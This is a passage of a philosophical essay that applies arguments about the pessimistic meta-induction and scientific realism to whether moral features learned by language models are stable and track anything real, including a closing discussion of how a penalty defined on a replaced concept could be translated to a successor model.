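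Some philosophers deny that the no-miracles argument neglects base rates. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge assumes we pick theories at random from a population, which we do not. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories. But Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version of the argument is unlikely to succeed. The reply about well-established theories also does little to support moral features, because researchers have only begun to test them.

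### Turnover in a single place

Marc Lange objected in 2002 that a long list of discarded theories may be weak evidence about the current ones. In Saatsi's version of his example, you join a company's ten-member board and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. This doesn't show that most of the board will be gone soon, because nine members may have served throughout while 240 people came and went in the seat you now occupy.

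Features could behave in the same way. Suppose a model has ten features for a task, and training replaces the tenth 50 times but never changes the other nine. The model will have discarded 50 of the 60 features it has had, or 83%, even though nine of its current ten are stable. Pythia-160M's successive features for repeated text are something like the tenth feature, because they all did the same job but a count of discarded features would include each earlier one separately.

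Lange's remedy is to ask what share of the theories accepted at a typical past moment were false. In the example with ten features, only one in ten of those present at any past moment would later disappear. Bayazit and colleagues' results allow a rough count of this kind for grammatical agreement in Pythia-1B. Of the nine important features they found at 4 billion tokens, two (22%) had lost all measurable effect by the end of training, though this is a very small sample from a single task.

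Saatsi replies that Lange's objection doesn't apply to Laudan's argument, because Laudan concludes that success is an unreliable test for truth, not that current theories will be replaced. If that conclusion is correct, it would still hold even if no one ever replaces a current theory. Lange's objection therefore weakens the prediction that later models will replace a cruelty feature, but it does not show that the model's performance is a reason to trust that feature.

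The stability of the nine features also does not show that they are accurate. Saatsi points out that a realist would need a further argument that truth best explains why a theory is both successful and long-lived. Inherited weights, similar training text and the usefulness of some shortcuts could also explain why features last.

### Sampling

An induction also depends on the choice of cases. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, complains that Laudan picked his theories to argue against realism. For a fairer sample, Mizrahi searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. Scientists still accept 32 of the things these entries name, such as photons and isotopes, and have abandoned three, including the ether. The status of the other five, such as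 the multiverse, is in dispute.

This sample is biased too, because a modern dictionary of chemistry or physics mainly covers terms still in use. It would be fairer to draw the entries from a dictionary from 1850 and count how many are still used. Studies of networks can have the same bias, as when Sawmya and colleagues looked only for features of the largest Pythia model.

The published cases are subject to selection bias in both directions. The texture and grokking cases attracted attention because something striking seemed to change, which favours pessimism. Studies that transfer directions between models are biased towards persistence, because they usually start with directions that work in the smaller model. Crosscoders come closer to an unselected sample because they collect features from every checkpoint, including features that later fade. In Pythia-160M, most of the features that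 emerged during training lasted.

Even a random sample supports an induction only if its members are alike in the relevant way. We can learn the melting point of all copper from one pure piece because all copper has the same structure. Norton (2026) reports in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* that the philosopher Elay Shech looked for facts that could similarly connect past theories to present ones, but found that the methods, scientists and explanations of different periods had too little in common.

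The language models in the record resemble one another more than the sciences do. Nearly all are transformers, and they learned to predict text from overlapping collections of writing. We therefore have a better basis for inferring from one language model to the next than from phlogiston to genetics. An inference from image classifiers or AlphaZero to language models lacks this advantage.

Norton's main complaint is that the pessimistic induction ignores the evidence for current theories. A chemist has direct evidence that oxygen takes part in combustion, so the failure of phlogiston is at most a reason for caution. We have much less direct evidence about moral features. In Reblitz-Richardson's work, two sets of examples gave very different directions for care in the same model. With so little to go on, it is more reasonable to give some weight to what happened to other features.

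### The growth of science and of training compute

Ludwig Fahrbach argues that Laudan's examples come from a small and unrepresentative part of the history of science. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, uses this number to measure scientific work. If the work done per year doubles n times over a recent period, that period's share of all the work ever done is

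r = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the last 40 years account for 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of all of it. Fahrbach calculates that scientists have done at least 80% of all their work since 1950 and 95% since 1915. He says that they had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by about 1915, and that the most successful theories have been almost entirely stable over the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution and the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases.

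The computation used to train AI models has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the amount used for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. If the number of such models trained each year stays constant, Fahrbach's formula implies that the latest year accounts for 80% of all the computation so far, and the latest two years for 96%. By this measure, AlphaZero, ResNet-50 and LLaMA-2, all from 2023 or earlier, fall within the first 1% of the computation.

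This makes the record of discarded features look even less representative than Laudan's list. But the first part of Fahrbach's argument only removes the pessimist's evidence. His optimism depends on the second part, which is that the best theories remained stable while scientists did most of their work. Researchers have no comparable evidence about the moral features of frontier models.

The philosopher Brad Wray also objects that scientists could have made Fahrbach's argument in 1890 or 1950, when most scientific work was recent too, and would have been wrong about many of their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* replies that scientists are not equally justified at every date, because later theories may be closer to the truth. Someone could have made the same argument about AI models every year or two, so anyone who makes it now needs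 to explain what has changed besides the amount of computation.

Florian Müller argues that scientific work brings diminishing returns, and more computation likewise does not guarantee proportionally more success. Fahrbach's *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* accordingly compares success directly, and its central claim is that the best current theories have made far more successful predictions than any of the refuted theories did.

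The nearest equivalent for a language model is its pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart in which the loss of Anthropic's models falls over time. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. The falling loss is therefore good evidence that models are better at predicting what people write, including what they write about right and wrong, but it does not show whether the finished assistants handle moral questions better.

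### Concepts that no model has formed

Kyle Stanford's 2006 argument from unconceived alternatives relies less on the number of past failures than the standard pessimistic induction does. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of a theory that later turned out to be better supported than the one they held. Their evidence favoured the existing theory partly because they had not compared it with its strongest rival. Scientists today may be in the same position without knowing it.

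OLMo-2 1B, for example, never learned to compare countries by area, although the 32B model did. We can see what the smaller model lacked because we have the larger one, but we have no better model against which to check the most capable model at any given time.

Human moral concepts have gaps of this kind too. The term "sexual harassment" came into use only in the 1970s. Before then, people often described the same behaviour as flirting or a private nuisance. A model trained only on older text might recognise cruelty and unfairness quite well but have no single feature for this common wrong.

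Norton replies to Kyle Stanford that we may be mistaken, but this doesn't show that we are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that theories no one has thought of yet are a serious threat only if they would overturn current ones. The concept of sexual harassment supplemented older concepts, such as coercion and unfairness, without showing that those concepts tracked nothing. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' simplified network gains features as it grows and keeps the ones it had.

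Moral concepts can also displace one another. Many people once judged sexual acts by whether they were "natural" and now judge them by whether everyone involved consents. The newer concept serves much the same purpose but sorts cases differently, so people who accept the change see the older concept rather like the ether. A future model might have concepts that replace some of ours in the same way. The possibility of unconceived concepts is therefore a strong reason to expect gaps in current models, but a weaker reason to think that any particular concept, such as cruelty, is mistaken.

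### Whether moral features belong with the others

Most of the record concerns grammar, images and chess. It bears on moral features only if they belong to the same reference class, the group of cases from which we generalise. Fahrbach discusses inductions that stay within one scientific field, such as medicine. Later research contradicted 16% of 49 highly cited clinical studies and found weaker effects for another 16%. These figures give us reason to doubt other clinical studies, but little reason to doubt that the brain consists of neurons.

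The same training forms a language model's moral and grammatical features in the same activation space, where they compete for limited room. If a feature's survival depends on how widely useful it is, then a concept that comes up often in text, such as harm, should last longer than one that comes up rarely, whatever its subject. It is therefore reasonable to put moral and grammatical features in one class when making predictions about replacement.

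Whether a feature tracks anything real is a different question, and the best comparison depends on what "real" means. If a moral feature only has to track a stable pattern in human judgement, grammar is a close comparison. "The teachers are" is correct because English speakers use the verb that way, so they can't all be mistaken. But if there are moral facts that whole societies can get wrong, a model's success at grammar is no guide to whether its moral features track them. Chess is then a closer comparison, since every player can be wrong about a position under the rules, but a language model's training includes nothing like the result of a game.

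This difference affects what a model's success can show. Suppose moral facts exist and prevailing opinion is wrong about one yes-or-no question in ten. A feature that followed the facts perfectly would match people's answers 90% of the time, and one that followed opinion would match them every time, so training that rewards agreement with people would favour the feature that followed opinion. In the base-rate example, success was evidence of accuracy because real features were nine times as likely to succeed, but here a feature that follows the moral facts is slightly less likely to succeed than one that follows opinion.

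The pessimist can therefore argue, without a history of discarded features, that a model's agreement with people does not show that it has found moral facts beyond human judgement. People may usually be right about morality, which would make following their opinions a good way of following the facts, but support for this has to come from ethics and human history, not from the success of neural networks.

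Persistence is just as hard to interpret. A feature for wrongness might survive in every generation of models only because the opinions in their training text stay the same. It might also change because those opinions change. Many people who once approved of beating children as a punishment now consider it cruel, and a model trained on newer text should reflect this. If the feature is meant to track human judgement, the change makes it more accurate, but anyone counting turnover would record it as evidence for pessimism.

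A model trained only on old text would allow a better test. Suppose the writers of that text mostly approved of beating children, but the model's cruelty feature still responded strongly to descriptions of it. The feature would then have matched a judgement that people reached only later, which would be somewhat like Fresnel's bright spot. This would show that the feature does more than repeat the opinions in the model's training text, though it would not prove that the later judgement is correct.

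### Moral error and moral reference

Evan Williams made a pessimistic induction from human history in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He argued that our society is probably committing some serious wrong without realising it, because most past societies did, and their members were often as confident as we are. Slavery is the obvious example. He also argued that there are so many ways to go wrong that we are unlikely to have avoided them all. If we had a 95% chance of being right on each of 20 independent questions, our chance of being right on all of them would be only 36%.

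Some of the objections to Laudan apply here too. Slavery is a striking case of moral error, but we judge it an error by present moral standards. If those standards are better than the old ones, there has been progress, and our own errors may be fewer. Williams's conclusion requires only one serious error, so it survives this reply more easily than a claim that most of our moral beliefs are false. Language models learn from the writing of the same societies, so they may well acquire such an error, and agreement between several models would not reveal it.

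Still, a record of mistaken moral beliefs does not show that people discarded their moral concepts. Many defenders of slavery had a concept of cruelty, and some slave codes prohibited cruelty to slaves. Opponents of slavery used much the same concept but recognised that slavery itself was cruel.

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) explains how a moral term could keep referring to the same thing while people's beliefs about it change. His view draws on the causal theory of reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the word "electricity." Scientists introduced the word for whatever causes certain effects, so rival theories could be about the same thing. Boyd held that moral terms similarly refer to the properties that regulate how we use them over time. People in 1800 and people today could then mean the same thing by "good" even though they disagree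 about what is good.

If this is right, a model's feature might refer to cruelty through the people who wrote its training text. Real cruelty influences what people call cruel, and their writing shapes the feature. The feature could then be about cruelty even if it misses some cases, and a later model could correct those mistakes without adopting a new concept.

The causal theory also risks making successful reference too easy. If "phlogiston" meant whatever causes burning, the word would have referred to something. Likewise, if a feature refers to whatever regularly activates it, then a feature that responds to angry vocabulary accurately represents angry vocabulary, and we are wrong to call it "cruelty". To use Boyd's account, we would need to show that cruelty itself, and not just the words that often accompany it, regulates the feature.

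In a well-known objection to Boyd's view, two communities' use of "good" depends on different properties, such as overall well-being in one and respect for rights in the other. The theory implies that they mean different things by the word and so aren't disagreeing, but they seem to disagree about what to do. The same problem could arise with two models trained on different writing. If their features for "good" responded to different properties, both might be accurate on Boyd's account, and we would still have to decide which model's advice to follow.

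### When a goal depends on a replaced concept

Someone who rejects moral realism may see no point in these questions about reference, but it would still matter to them if a network replaced its concepts. Peter de Blanc described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal may be defined in terms of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined, because the things it refers to have no exact equivalent in the new one. De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching the states of the two models as closely as possible.

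The translation may be ambiguous even when the match looks excellent. Suppose developers penalise a model's outputs in proportion to the activation of a cruelty feature. In the next model, separate features for suffering, malice and the victim's helplessness have taken its place. The developers could try to rebuild the old feature as a weighted sum:

cruelty ≈ a × suffering + b × malice + c × helplessness

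If the three new features always have the same strength in the developers' examples, the data determine only the sum of their weights, a + b + c. Putting all the weight on suffering fits as well as putting it all on malice. But the first formula penalises a description of painful but necessary surgery and ignores a failed attempt to torment someone, while the second does the reverse. To choose between them, the developers would need examples in which suffering and malice differ in strength, and would have to say which of those examples they had meant the penalty to cover.
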